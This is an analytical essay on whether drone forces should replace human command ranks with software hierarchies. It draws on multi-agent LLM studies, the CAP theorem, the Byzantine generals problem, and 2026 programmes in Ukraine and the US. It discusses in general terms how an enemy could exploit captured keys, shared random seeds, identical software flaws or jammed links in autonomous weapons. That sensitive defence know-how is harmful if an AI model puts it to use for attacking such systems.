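Financial analysis divides easily, since one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. The steps in crafting have to be done in order. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and makes the object. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did necessary work. On average across all six tasks, the teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents.

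Central checking limited the spread of mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, on a scale where a single agent scores 1. Independent teams scored 17.2 and centralised teams 4.4. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, so the effect on results was much smaller. Adding agents also tended to worsen results once a single agent could complete about 45 percent of the tasks. The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably pass that mark more often, which would favour fewer nodes.

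*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares a growing team of agents to a growing firm, where each new member should add more than it costs. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. That number is close to the Marine Corps' limit of seven subordinates, but probably by coincidence, since the experiment measured token use, not how many agents one manager could direct.

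Ji, Hyun and Chen (2026), in *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI*, came closer to military work, with funding from the U.S. Army and DARPA. They simulated 25 wildfire missions with up to 50 firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters, all run by language models. In some missions, a drone drops out or a helicopter fails while carrying people. One kind of manager assigns jobs that can be done at the same time. Another divides the mission into phases and starts each one when the last is complete.

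Hierarchies that a human expert designed for each mission succeeded in 53.1 percent of runs. Those that a language model designed succeeded in 42.2 percent when a second model criticised the design and 35.2 percent without that criticism. Four earlier systems succeeded in between 6.9 and 13.5 percent. Those systems also differed in their methods and instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hierarchy.

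The best hierarchies were also nearly flat. The expert's designs averaged 1.2 levels of managers, so in most missions one manager must have directed everyone. Even the hardest mission, with 50 workers, had only one top manager and five managers below it. A Marine platoon of similar size has a platoon leader, squad leaders and fire team leaders. Language models that designed hierarchies without a critic tended to add unnecessary managers and layers, and those teams did worse. These results are the best evidence so far against copying the human ranks.

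Agachan and colleagues isolated one power that comes with rank, that of sending work back. Their teams wrote market reports about 43 laptops, once with a manager who could demand up to two revisions and once with one who could only comment. A panel of language models rated the reports' usefulness at 4.62 out of 5 when the manager could demand revisions and 4.72 when the manager could only comment. The difference is small, but the teams whose manager could demand revisions used 51.5 percent more tokens, and their reports contained 53 percent more hedging words. Their first drafts were about as good as the other teams' reports, so the revisions seem to have made the reports worse.

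Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority helps when a manager can verify the work and hurts when it can only give feedback. A company node that rejects a platoon's plan without any information of its own can only give feedback. The flat teams still had a manager passing work along in a fixed order, so they were not a mesh of equals. Other results conflict with this one. Agachan and colleagues report that *OrgAgent* (2026), which divides agents into governance, execution and compliance layers, found that hierarchy improved reading comprehension and multi-step question answering.

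Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, argues most directly against copying human organisations. In more than 20,000 runs with up to 256 agents, agents did best when they worked in a fixed order. Each one read what the earlier agents had finished, then chose its own role or stayed out. An AI judge rated their work 14 percent higher than work from teams whose coordinator assigned the roles, and 44 percent higher than work from teams whose members all chose at once.

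Working in order is slow, however, because sixteen agents need sixteen steps. With a coordinator they need two, one to assign the work and one for everyone to do it. A force under attack could seldom wait for all sixteen. Choosing roles freely also suited only capable models. In one test it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5 percent and lowered GLM-5's by 9.6 percent.

All of these tasks are far from combat. No enemy tries to deceive the agents, jams or forges their messages, or attacks the manager. The wildfires are the closest, since they spread and make old observations useless, but the simulation moves forward in steps, so the fire doesn't spread while the managers confer. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how a drone force would fight.

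The difference between tasks that can be divided and tasks that must be done in order probably does carry over to military operations. Watching a river can be divided into parts, as financial analysis can. An assault across the river must be done in order, because scouts have to find a site and engineers have to clear the mines before the boats can go in. Software that copied the human ranks would use the same structure for both operations, whereas Ji and colleagues' expert designed a new one for each mission.

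### Tactical generals and mission command

Senior officers were already bypassing lower levels, as Simonetti and Tripodi feared in 2020, more than a decade earlier. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes senior American officers who used drone video to direct small units themselves. One four-star general was proud of having watched a compound for two hours, ordered the strike and chosen the size of the bomb. During a raid in Iraq, a brigadier general radioed a special forces captain four levels below to tell him where to put individual soldiers.

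Singer objects that a general who does a captain's job leaves his own undone. Such generals also know less than they think. During Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watching live video mistook al-Qaeda fighters for Americans because the plan had Americans there. In Iraq a year later, General Tommy Franks saw no enemy units near some of his own on a digital map and decided that his units were idle. They were in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against groups too small to appear on the map. A Marine officer in Afghanistan received conflicting orders from three senior commanders at once. One told him to seize a town 50 miles away, another to seize only the road outside it, and the third to stay within five miles of his base.

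Software would solve the problem of the general's limited time, since copies of a program could watch every compound at once, but the other problems would remain. A central program that predicts friendly troops on a mountain could mislabel the people it detects there and overlook groups that aren't on its map. Three headquarters with their own programs could also send a unit conflicting orders, and do it faster.

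*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that AI can strengthen mission command. The article traces mission command largely to nineteenth-century technology, which made armies too fast and too spread out for anyone to control a battle from the centre. Computers might restore that control, and Robert Bateman predicted in 1996 that mission command would end with the last non-digital company command.

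According to the article, the right degree of central control depends on the level of command and the situation. Large central models suit intelligence and campaign planning at the top. Small programs on drones and vehicles let front-line units analyse what they see and act on it, which matters more when cyberattacks or jamming cut them off. Commanders could temporarily take back control to coordinate a large operation, then delegate again.

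The article also criticises the common formula "centralised planning and decentralised execution", because even Russia's detailed style of command leaves execution to subordinates. By that reasoning, putting a computer on a drone isn't mission command if the computer only follows a schedule. It would have to be able to change its plan without permission when the commander's intent required it.

But the article offers no experimental evidence that AI will be used this way. It predicts that Western armies will do well because they have a tradition of delegating, yet Singer's generals came from one of those armies. It also cites a French Army observation that centralising digital tools can slow subordinates down or discourage them from acting on their own. The technology allows both outcomes, and the result depends largely on whether senior officers are willing to leave to subordinates the decisions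 they could make themselves.

Benjamin Jensen, a scholar of international relations and a U.S. Army reserve officer, argues in American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* that modern military staffs still resemble Napoleon's but have grown so large that they are hard to coordinate and easy to target. He wants AI agents to combine intelligence, draft plans and take over routine work, so that a smaller team can prepare more options.

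Jensen led a team at CSIS that compared staff designs in three scenarios: a blockade, a campaign of missile strikes and an island landing. In one design, the Adaptive Staff Model, people and AI agents keep revising plans together and give the commander a set of options. Jensen says it beat the other designs with every AI model the team tried, but he gives no scores and doesn't explain what counted as better. His work supports smaller headquarters but not a software hierarchy, since a staff is outside the chain of command and shrinking it would leave every echelon in place.

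Ranks also train future commanders, a function that neither Galbraith's theory nor Radner's covers. A former commander of a Predator drone squadron told Singer he worried that lieutenants who learned to rely on the people watching the screens would become colonels and generals with no experience of making decisions. If software filled all the lieutenants' posts, the people writing high-level directives might never have led a platoon. A hybrid force may therefore have to keep people in some junior posts even where software would do the job faster.

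## Keeping command together when links and nodes are lost

The comparison of four ways to cover a river assumed that the control nodes' computers survive and that every message arrives. A real enemy would jam the links, destroy nodes and send false reports. In a human hierarchy, the senior lieutenant takes over when a captain dies. An automated hierarchy seems able to handle such a loss better, because the same program can run in several places at once.

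### Copies of the commander

The contributor who doubted that computers could coordinate perfectly in battle later debated this idea online with an engineer who works on embedded control systems. The engineer proposed three layers of software agents. The agent in each machine plans a route to its destination or reports that it can't get there. A second-layer agent leads a small group through one of a fixed set of trained missions, such as clearing a building. A third-layer agent runs the battle under the direction of human generals, who might draw a box around part of a city and order it to clear every building inside. Agents in the upper two layers check with the layer below whether a plan is possible.

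Many vehicles also run a copy of the agent one level above their own. The program is deterministic, so copies that have the same data and the same random seed (the starting number for their random choices) issue the same orders. In each cycle, three to five copies broadcast their orders and the subordinates follow the majority. If a shell destroys one of these vehicles, the other copies have already sent the same orders, so the group doesn't lose a cycle.

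The critic's main objection was that the copies won't have the same data. Suppose a scout reports boats on the southern bank, and jamming keeps the report from two of five copies. Three copies order the group south and two order it to stay. A drone that hears all five goes south, but a drone that hears only three, including the two that missed the report, stays, so the group splits. The critic pointed out that such disagreements had occurred even among the space shuttle's computers, which had carefully designed wired connections.

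The engineer replied that a copy could safely miss a cycle because it keeps no memory of its own and computes its orders from the latest observations and the values that the copies agreed on in the previous cycle. But a commander without memory loses track of an enemy tank as soon as the tank drives behind a house. If the agreed values include the tank, every copy has to receive them, so the radio's capacity limits the commander's memory. The engineer then suggested sending only the changes, as the strategy game *Age of Empires* did over slow modems. The critic answered that such a game stalls when a player's connection fails, whereas a battle continues.

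The engineer proposed laser links because radio broadcasts reveal where the commanders are. The critic objected that smoke, fog and dust block lasers, and that a beam reaches only one receiver at a time, so messages to a whole group would need relays and take longer.

### Consistent orders or continued action

The stalled game illustrates the CAP theorem, a general limit that the computer scientist Eric Brewer described in 2000. CAP stands for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. As Gilbert and Lynch explain in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (2012), a system is consistent if its nodes answer as a single central computer would, and available if every request eventually gets an answer. A partition splits the network into groups that can't exchange messages. The theorem states that no system can guarantee both consistency and availability if its network can be partitioned. *A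 Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) traces knowledge of this trade-off back to the 1970s.

The proof is short and also works with a military example. Suppose a battalion node records the boundary between two companies, and other nodes keep copies of the record. Jamming cuts off the battalion node, and a company asks one of the other nodes where the boundary is. The battalion may have just moved it to the mill or to the church. The node has received the same messages in either case, so it can't tell which. It can answer and risk being wrong, or leave the company without an answer until the link returns.

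A slow network can cause the same trouble. If there is no limit on how long messages take, a node can't tell a late message from a lost one. Gilbert and Lynch add that in most real systems an answer that comes late enough is as bad as no answer.

Brewer later said that the usual summary of his theorem, "two out of three", was somewhat misleading. According to Wikipedia's *CAP theorem*, he pointed out that designers have to sacrifice consistency or availability only while a partition lasts. This is reassuring for a website whose network rarely fails, but an army's enemy can try to cause a partition at the start of an attack, when consistency and availability matter most.

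A common compromise is to let only a majority of a node's copies act. If a company node has five copies and jamming separates three from two, the three continue and the two stop. Suppose each copy has a 20 percent chance of being out of action, independently of the others. The chance that fewer than three remain is about 6 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single copy. The copies help much less if one jammer reaches all five, because they then fail together. The rule may also stop the wrong copies, since the two isolated ones could be closest to the enemy.

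Designers can also vary how much consistency they require. Gilbert and Lynch give the example of an airline, which can sell tickets from a slightly outdated count while most seats are empty but needs exact numbers as the plane fills. Similarly, a force with 200 missiles could let each company fire without asking, then require permission for the last ten. If jamming then prevented a company from asking, the company would either hold its fire or risk using a missile that another company had already claimed.

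The guarantees can also differ between levels. Nodes near the bottom of a geographical hierarchy are usually closer together and better connected, so they can more easily agree and keep working. A section whose drones are close together can stay coordinated after it loses contact with the battalion. If the drones took all their orders from one distant centre, losing contact with it would leave them without a commander. This is a better reason to keep echelons than the nine seconds the copied hierarchy saved at the river.

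### Two armies that have to guess

The engineer argued that groups could merge their records once the link returned. The critic replied with an example in which merging comes too late. Two allied armies, A and B, face an enemy army that can defeat either one alone but loses to both together. The enemy can stay at home and defend, advance along a northern road that only A can see, or advance along a southern road that only B can see. The allies can't wait, because the enemy has a stronger economy and will eventually win. They can't ignore an advance and attack the enemy's base either, because the enemy moves faster and would destroy their bases first.

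With a working link, the allies always win because they tell each other what they see and send both armies to the right place. If the link fails and A sees nothing on the northern road, A can't tell whether the enemy is on the southern road, where A has to join B in defending, or at home, where A has to join B in attacking. If A guesses that the enemy is at home when it is actually advancing in the south, B sees the enemy, defends alone and loses. When the link returns, the two sets of records merge easily, but A's army is still in the wrong place and B's has been destroyed.

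The critic put the enemy's chance of winning at 50 percent. The allies can hold it to that only if they prepare. They have two sensible rules to choose from:

- An army that sees nothing attacks the enemy's base. This wins if the enemy has stayed at home.
- An army that sees nothing joins its ally. This wins if the enemy has advanced.

If the allies toss one coin in advance to choose a rule for both armies, they win half the time whatever the enemy does. If each army tosses its own coin after the link fails, they sometimes choose different rules. When each attacks with probability *t*, they beat an enemy at home with probability *t*² and an advancing enemy with probability 1 − *t*. Their guaranteed chance of winning is highest when these two probabilities are equal, at *t* ≈ 0.62, where it is about 38 percent.

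The engineer's shared random seed would let copies that had lost contact still make the same guess. But an enemy that captured a vehicle and extracted the seed would know the guess in advance and could win every time. The engineer had argued that captured information would matter little because the side with more armed vehicles would win. The critic offered to test this claim by playing chess without a queen against an opponent who couldn't see the critic's pieces.

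### Nodes that send false messages

An enemy who takes over a node can silence it or make it send false messages. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how many nodes a group needs if some of them may send false messages. In their problem, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. In a computer system, a loyal node is one that works correctly.

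Three nodes can't manage this if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose a company node orders the first platoon to attack, but the second platoon tells the first that its own order was to retreat. Either the second platoon is lying or the company sent two different orders, and the first platoon can't tell which. It has to attack, because the company may be loyal. By the same reasoning, the second platoon has to retreat if the company tells it to. A traitorous company node can therefore make one platoon attack and the other retreat.

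A third platoon solves the problem, because the platoons can tell one another what the company ordered and each follow the majority. In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 nodes to cope with *f* traitors. If 3*f* nodes were enough, three nodes could each simulate *f* of them and so solve the three-node case, which has no solution. Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement, such as getting the generals to attack within ten minutes of one another, takes just as many loyal nodes.

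In the engineer's design, the scout that sends a report counts as one of the nodes. A scout and three copies of the commander can therefore tolerate one traitor, if the copies compare what they heard before acting. A scout and five copies can still tolerate only one, and tolerating two requires a sixth copy. Lamport and colleagues' method takes 9 messages for four nodes, 156 for seven and 3,609 for ten, so a force that compared every report this way would use up much of its radio capacity.

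Unforgeable signatures remove the 3*f* + 1 limit. The two platoons can show each other the orders that the company signed. If the company signed both "attack" and "retreat", each platoon has proof of the deception, and both follow a rule set in advance. Three nodes can then tolerate one traitor, and larger groups any number. But each node must have its own secret key. The engineer's vehicles would share one key, so an enemy who extracted it from a wreck could send messages in any vehicle's name. The engineer's safeguard was a self-destruct mechanism using thermite, an incendiary.

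Signatures don't protect against jamming. Lamport and colleagues assume that messages between loyal nodes arrive, and their method for signed messages works only while the loyal nodes can reach one another without relying on traitors. In their method, lieutenants who receive no order retreat by default. An enemy could make a drone force with that default retreat by silencing its commander, but a default of attacking could be far worse.

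The copies can also agree on a false report. A decoy tank can fool a loyal scout, whose signed report will then mislead every copy in the same way. For this reason, Lamport and colleagues recommend several radars as well as several computers in a missile defence system. However, scouts of the same type might all mistake the decoy for a real tank.

### One flaw in every vehicle

Copying a program also copies its mistakes. Suppose each of 100 vehicles has a 10 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. On average ten fail, and more than twenty fail less than once in a thousand battles. If all 100 instead share a flaw that the enemy has a 10 percent chance of finding, the average loss is still ten, but the force loses every vehicle in one battle out of ten. Adding more identical copies does not reduce that risk.

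Such flaws can be simple. In *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, Watling (2023) points out that software trained to recognise people may miss someone walking under a cardboard box. He cites a news report of U.S. Marines who fooled a DARPA robot in this way. A human sentry who made that mistake would endanger one post, but a program used at every post could make it at all of them on the same night.

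The engineer expected training against simulated opponents to produce nearly perfect tactics, with nothing left to exploit. Programmers could also correct any bug after a battle, and the next drones would learn from earlier losses. The critic replied that OpenAI's program for the computer game Dota 2 had beaten professionals and then lost ten times to a little-known team. A correction is also useless to a force that has already lost the war. An enemy with a captured vehicle could test its software at leisure and save what it learned for an important attack. The critic has the better argument, because winning many simulated battles doesn't show that a program has no exploitable weakness.

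### Power, delay and jamming on land

Computer science work on this problem leaves out battery power. Watling concludes from trials of communications equipment and observation of exercises and operations that most front-line units don't have enough power for links that are both fast and able to carry a lot of data. Processing large amounts of data also takes power, which pushes analysis back towards headquarters. Relaying traffic drains the batteries of front-line radios, and if a radio runs out of power, the links that depend on it fail too.

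Lost links weaken the decision-bandwidth argument because the largest computers would be far from the front, and front-line units would benefit from them only while the links worked. A drone that has lost contact has only the decision bandwidth of the computer it can carry and power. Watling adds that battlefield data is growing faster than the capacity of the links.

A headquarters full of computers is also a good target for missiles. Spreading it over several sites makes it harder to destroy but leaves it entirely dependent on its network, because staff can no longer walk across the room to talk when a cable fails.

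Watling expects constant, patchy disruption of communications. He doubts that an enemy could jam every frequency over a large area for long, because the powerful transmitters needed would be easy to find and strike. Friendly units will also switch off their radios to hide. The main danger is then that a commander acts on an old map without realising it. Watling wants networks that lose functions gradually and predictably, and that show users when their information is out of date. A software node would need the same warning, with a time attached to every position on its map.

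He proposes three networks because no single one meets every need:

- Companies use a mesh, in which every radio passes on messages for the others. It can route around a hill or a lost radio, but it uses power constantly and becomes less reliable as it grows, so it can't connect a whole army.
- Fire control needs very little delay. Target reports take whichever route is fastest at that moment, through aircraft, relay drones or satellites.
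- Commanders leave orders in a shared data store, which units check by satellite when they can. Sender and receiver don't have to be connected at the same time, so brief jamming does little harm.

A shared store suits the upper levels of a software hierarchy, where a battalion node might replan only every two hours. A section that replans every 50 seconds can't work through a shared store and has to rely on the mesh.

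Armies in Ukraine have also used a simpler defence: attack drones that unroll a fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jamming can't interrupt the cable's signal, but the cable connects each drone only to its operator, so it does little to help many weapons coordinate.

Watling also proposes a partial safeguard against captured equipment. A radio would need the right settings and its user's credentials, and people already on the network would have to approve its request to join. Any member could remove a dead soldier's radio from the network. In a drone-only force, software would have to detect that an apparently normal node had come under enemy control.

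### What the remedies cost

The engineer eventually accepted the critic's objections but didn't think they ruled out the design. Machines that lost their commander would fight alone or in smaller groups, following their last orders. The engineer also conceded that making the software robust enough would take years of testing. A force could prepare for such isolation in several ways, but each makes coordination harder.

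Delegated authority lets an isolated unit act without asking for permission. A platoon of drones guarding a river might have standing permission to fire on any military vehicle that crosses. It can then respond when communications are cut, but two platoons may fire missiles at the same vehicle. Watling would let a battalion call directly on guns assigned to support it, but he prefers central control of scarce, advanced munitions. Front-line units have fewer sensors to confirm a distant target, and they don't know what else is approaching or which other unit needs the missile more.

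Software could also receive the **commander's intent in machine-readable form**. The river platoon's file might give the purpose (no enemy vehicle reaches the town), the order of priorities, the areas it must not enter and the losses it may accept. Orders in 4D/RCS can include a reason, and this file would let a node use that reason. Two isolated platoons with the same file would pursue the same aim. They could still act at cross purposes if they had different information, as armies A and B could even though both wanted to meet the enemy together. The file also takes time to write and test, and an enemy who captured it could predict how every unit would react.

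**Planned succession** names the node that takes over when a commander fails. But jamming can make a working commander appear dead, and if the deputy takes over at once, the force has two commanders who give conflicting orders. One solution is a time limit on authority. Suppose a majority of the copies renews the company node's authority every 20 seconds, for 60 seconds each time. If jamming cuts off the company node, it must stop giving orders when its time runs out, and the deputy may start only after that. Platoons that have lost contact therefore wait between 40 and 60 seconds for a new commander. A shorter limit would reduce the wait, but brief interference would then remove a working commander more often.

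**Varied software** limits the damage from a shared flaw. If four different programs each ran a quarter of the force, and the enemy had an independent 10 percent chance of defeating each one, the chance of losing the whole force would fall from 10 percent with a single program to 0.01 percent. The chance of losing at least a quarter of it would rise from 10 percent to 34 percent. The programs would have to exchange orders in a common format, and engineers would have to test every combination. In practice their failures wouldn't be fully independent, because programs trained on similar data may make similar mistakes.

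Using different programs also conflicts with the engineer's majority vote, which depends on identical programs. Three different programs might propose three good but incompatible plans, leaving none with a majority. A designer could avoid this by running the same program on every copy of one commander and a different program in the neighbouring company. The two companies would then be less likely to fail together, but each would find it harder to predict what the other would do after losing contact.

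Information can also be lost when a group rejoins the force. The engineer gave the example of a small group that, while out of contact, sees an enemy fighter slip past. When the link returns, the software discards everything that doesn't seem relevant to the current situation and objectives, and the group never reports the fighter. Keeping every observation would avoid this, but the group would then need more time on the radio to catch up, while the enemy may still be jamming it.

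## From hybrid forces to drone-only forces

Hovhaness's fourth premise is that competition will gradually turn hybrid forces into drone-only ones. A force could be drone-only in three different senses:

- No people at the front: machines do all the work within easy reach of the enemy, though people may steer them from farther back.
- No people in tactical command: software fills the control nodes up to about battalion level, and people issue only high-level directives.
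- No people in supply and repair: machines load, recharge, recover and mend other machines.

A force can meet one of these conditions without the others. American crews in Nevada flew Predator drones over Afghanistan, so the pilots were not in danger, but people made every decision. An infantry company that took its orders from a program would have no human captain but would still have a hundred people at the front. Hovhaness expects a force with nobody at the front or in tactical command, though it could still have human mechanics.

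### Why competition might remove people

The best-known recent version of the argument is *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), by Isaac Flanagan and David Petraeus, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan and later ran the CIA. They expect drones to form units as large as a platoon or even a battalion that coordinate without human intervention, and conclude that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose".

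They give two reasons. Approval takes time, because a staff has to set out the options, a commander has to choose, and subordinates have to pass the order to the people steering the drones. Jamming can also cut the links across a whole sector, but a unit that can operate without them keeps attacking. The jamming argument is stronger, because losing the link stops every drone that needs approval, whereas slow approval matters only for some targets.

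Petraeus and Flanagan don't describe any battle that a force lost because it waited for approval. In their most impressive example of an attack by machines, people controlled the machines throughout. In December 2024, a Ukrainian National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with ground vehicles that laid and cleared mines and fired on the defenders, while drones watched and bombed from above. The pilots sat in separate places, followed shared video and timed their actions manually, and the machines didn't communicate with one another.

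Petraeus and Flanagan would keep human commanders, who would program the limits of a mission in advance. A commander might let the drones strike armoured vehicles in a certain corridor but require human confirmation within 500 metres of a school or hospital. People would also decide on escalation, how to treat the population, and whether a strike serves a political purpose. Their argument supports removing pilots and the approval of most individual strikes much more strongly than it supports removing the captain who sets the limits.

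Competition could still push both sides further than either wants. Petraeus and Flanagan warn that autonomous weapons might respond to each other's attacks so fast that a serious escalation begins without any commander ordering it. Suppose two equal armies each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and if only one gives up human approval, its chance rises to 70 percent. Each army's score is its percentage chance of winning, minus 10 points for each army that gives up approval, because each one adds a risk of escalation that harms both sides. The table shows army A's score first and army B's second.

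| | B keeps approval | B gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| A gives it up | 60, 20 | 30, 30 |

A and B each score higher by giving up approval, whatever the other does, so both end up with 30 points when they could have had 50. But if giving up approval raised an army's chance of winning by only 5 points, an army that did so alone would score 45, and both would do better to keep approval. In this model, an army gives up approval only if doing so raises its chance of winning by more than the harm its own software adds.

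The outcome can therefore vary by task. Shooting down incoming missiles leaves little time to decide and puts few bystanders at risk, so the gain probably exceeds the harm. Saving a few minutes on a plan to move a brigade overnight would rarely be worth much.

Armies also compete to save lives and money. *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, reports that after Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its crew of two took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. Cheap drones can also destroy very expensive equipment. Iranian drones damaged a $1.1 billion radar in Qatar, according to the Hoover Institution. These are strong reasons to take people and costly aircraft out of the enemy's reach, but they give armies little reason to replace a captain who already works from a bunker.

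### Ukraine and Russia in late 2026

CSIS estimates that drones fly about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. According to NDTV's *In 'Avengers: Age Of Ultron' Moment, Ukraine Launches 'Army Of Robots'* (2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, claimed in September that drones accounted for over 95 percent of battlefield strikes. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, puts their share of Russian casualties at about 70 percent. The three figures measure different things, so they can all be roughly right. Fedorov started Ukraine's drone programme and is now raising money for robots, so he has a reason to prefer the highest figure.

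The drones still need many people. CSIS counts three to six for a single strike by a first-person-view drone, a small attack drone whose pilot sees through its camera. Besides the pilot, an operator watches the sensors and the enemy's jamming, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack. Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth (2026) report in *Does the Evolution of Drone Warfare in Ukraine Constitute a Revolution* that such teams typically work two to five kilometres behind the front line. Russia values them so highly as targets that it drops 1,000-pound glide bombs on them. Drones have moved many soldiers a few kilometres back from the front, but others remain there.

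Software has already reduced the labor needed to destroy each target. Hoffman and colleagues cite an estimate by Bondar that one or two drones with AI guidance do the work of eight or nine without it. If a crew of four launches the drones one at a time, the labor per target falls from at least 32 person-flights to at most 8. Counting people per drone would miss this gain because the crew stays the same size, so an observer should also count people per target destroyed.

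Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone and hundreds of thousands of drones a month. To coordinate them, its forces rely on Delta, orchestration software that volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. Developers added functions as troops asked for them. Delta now keeps friendly drones out of one another's way, helps tell friend from foe, carries messages, and shares live video that AI analyses. It combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and civilians who write to a chatbot. Russian drone units use Glaz/Groza, which civilians developed, and Moscow is building an official counterpart to Delta called Svod.

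Delta shows people what is happening and helps them coordinate, but a human commander decides to attack on a typical strike, so none of this amounts to a software hierarchy. CSIS expects orchestration software to take over such decisions eventually. It also stresses that developers built Delta for front-line users, not to let a senior commander micromanage the whole force. The most successful orchestration software of the war has therefore strengthened the people at the bottom of the chain of command, which is some evidence against the idea that better software naturally leads to automated commanders.

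Drones also depend on people more than the word "autonomous" implies. CSIS finds that nobody has fielded a drone that can take a goal and, on its own, plan its route, navigate without GPS, find its target and choose how to strike, though Russia's V2U comes closest. Later in the same paper, CSIS states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, which is hard to reconcile with that finding unless "fully autonomous" means something less. Narrower autonomous functions are routine, such as steering through the last stretch of a flight if jamming cuts the link. Petraeus and Flanagan wrote in March that drones able to find and strike targets without continuous control numbered in the thousands, among millions of remotely controlled ones.

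On the ground, the change is fast but consists mostly of transport. Military Times' *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots* (2026) reports from official data that Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026, or about 800 a day. That is 3.3 times as many as in January. NDTV gives a total of about 112,000 missions from January to early September. Neither source's figures show how many robots arrived. Nearly all of the robots have a human operator, usually connected through Starlink satellites, so a mission may spare a driver a very dangerous trip but doesn't remove a person from the force.

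Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of its military in September 2024, and the branch's commander also became a deputy to the head of the armed forces. The change gives drone crews their own schools, careers and senior officers. Because the branch is made up of people who specialise in drones, its growth is a sign of a stronger hybrid force.

Fedorov wants to go further and eventually replace Ukraine's infantry with robots. In September 2026 he announced a private venture for this purpose, the Army of Robots. He gave it six months to achieve a first battlefield result with a humanoid-like robot and a year to carry out an assault without infantry. He also argues that Ukraine must start each new cycle first, because Russia copies Ukrainian inventions and produces them in greater numbers. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine’s former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced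 Army of Robots*, reports a target price of $10,000 to $20,000 per robot and a need for tens of thousands. At those prices, 30,000 robots would cost between $300 million and $600 million, which is not much for a country at war, and paying for them would be easier than making a robot that can do the work at that price.

### American and Chinese programmes

In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field large numbers of cheap autonomous drones across air, land and sea. The deadline was August 2025 (Brookings, 2025). Petraeus and Flanagan write that the Pentagon promised thousands of systems and delivered only hundreds.

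The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) replaced Replicator late in 2025 with a budget of $225 million. For fiscal year 2027, the administration requested $54.6 billion for it, about 240 times as much. Congress may not appropriate that amount, and the request is better evidence of what the Pentagon wants to buy than of what it can use.

On 30 September 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports his view that the lesson of the war in Ukraine is more about building a system that can adapt than about any one type of drone. A small team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. The team also recommends how to divide money among the services and is testing a way to buy equipment that brings operators and manufacturers together.

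Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, published details on 2 December of a memo that the project's leaders had issued two days earlier. They planned to do the following:

- direct the services on careers in robotics by 4 December;
- discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by 31 December;
- send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027;
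- bring the command to initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

They describe the command's mission as working with industry to build and sustain cheap unmanned capabilities quickly, and that mission does not include replacing commanders with software.

The president can create the command under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and Congress may have to pass legislation to grant the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants. Under the memo's fallback plan, Hegseth would delegate powers he already has. In October, Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up funds depend on a budget bill that may not pass.

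The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a similar command for robotic warfare, also under a four-star general, as Novelly (2026) reported in June in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. According to the National Law Review, the command would have its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests, but less power over purchases than Hegseth's version. Only the Senate's draft of the defence bill contained the proposal.

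The Army's plans show that this may produce a larger and more varied hybrid force, in which each traditional branch gets its own robots and keeps its people. In October the Army's acting secretary ordered autonomous units for aviation, armour, artillery, supply, engineers and training. He also wants faster fielding of obstacle-breaching robots and of "manned-unmanned teaming", in which crewed and uncrewed vehicles work together.

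China's plans are harder to judge. Petraeus and Flanagan report that it is investing heavily in what it calls "intelligentized warfare", which uses AI throughout command, targeting and coordination, and that its military has published doctrine on attacking an enemy's AI by corrupting data, disrupting algorithms and jamming. They name no Chinese unit that works this way and give no numbers. The virtual commander described earlier ran only in laboratory war games. The doctrine suggests that Chinese planners see automated command as open to attack, which would give them a reason to keep people as a backup.

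### Buying drones before learning to command them

Petraeus and Flanagan complain that the United States buys drones without working out how drone units should fight. In March 2026 they wrote that there was no joint doctrine for autonomous formations and that no major command had the task of writing one. Project Agincourt may eventually provide such a command, but it hasn't yet. The National's *Ex-CIA chief David Petraeus warns US has technology but no strategy* (2026) reports that in September Petraeus told members of Britain's House of Lords that Western armies needed a fundamentally different concept of warfare as well as drones and AI.

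The best historical evidence in The Hill's *The Pentagon could be about to make a $55 billion mistake* (2026) is the Predator drone, which needed nearly 150 people for each continuous patrol, including pilots, analysts, linguists and mechanics. A shortage of trained people, not of aircraft, limited the number of patrols. Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026), a summary of the same article, adds that less than 2 percent of the new autonomous warfare money, or under $1.1 billion, would go to doctrine and integration. The article calls on Congress to reserve at least 5 percent, or about $2.7 billion, for doctrine, training and force design.

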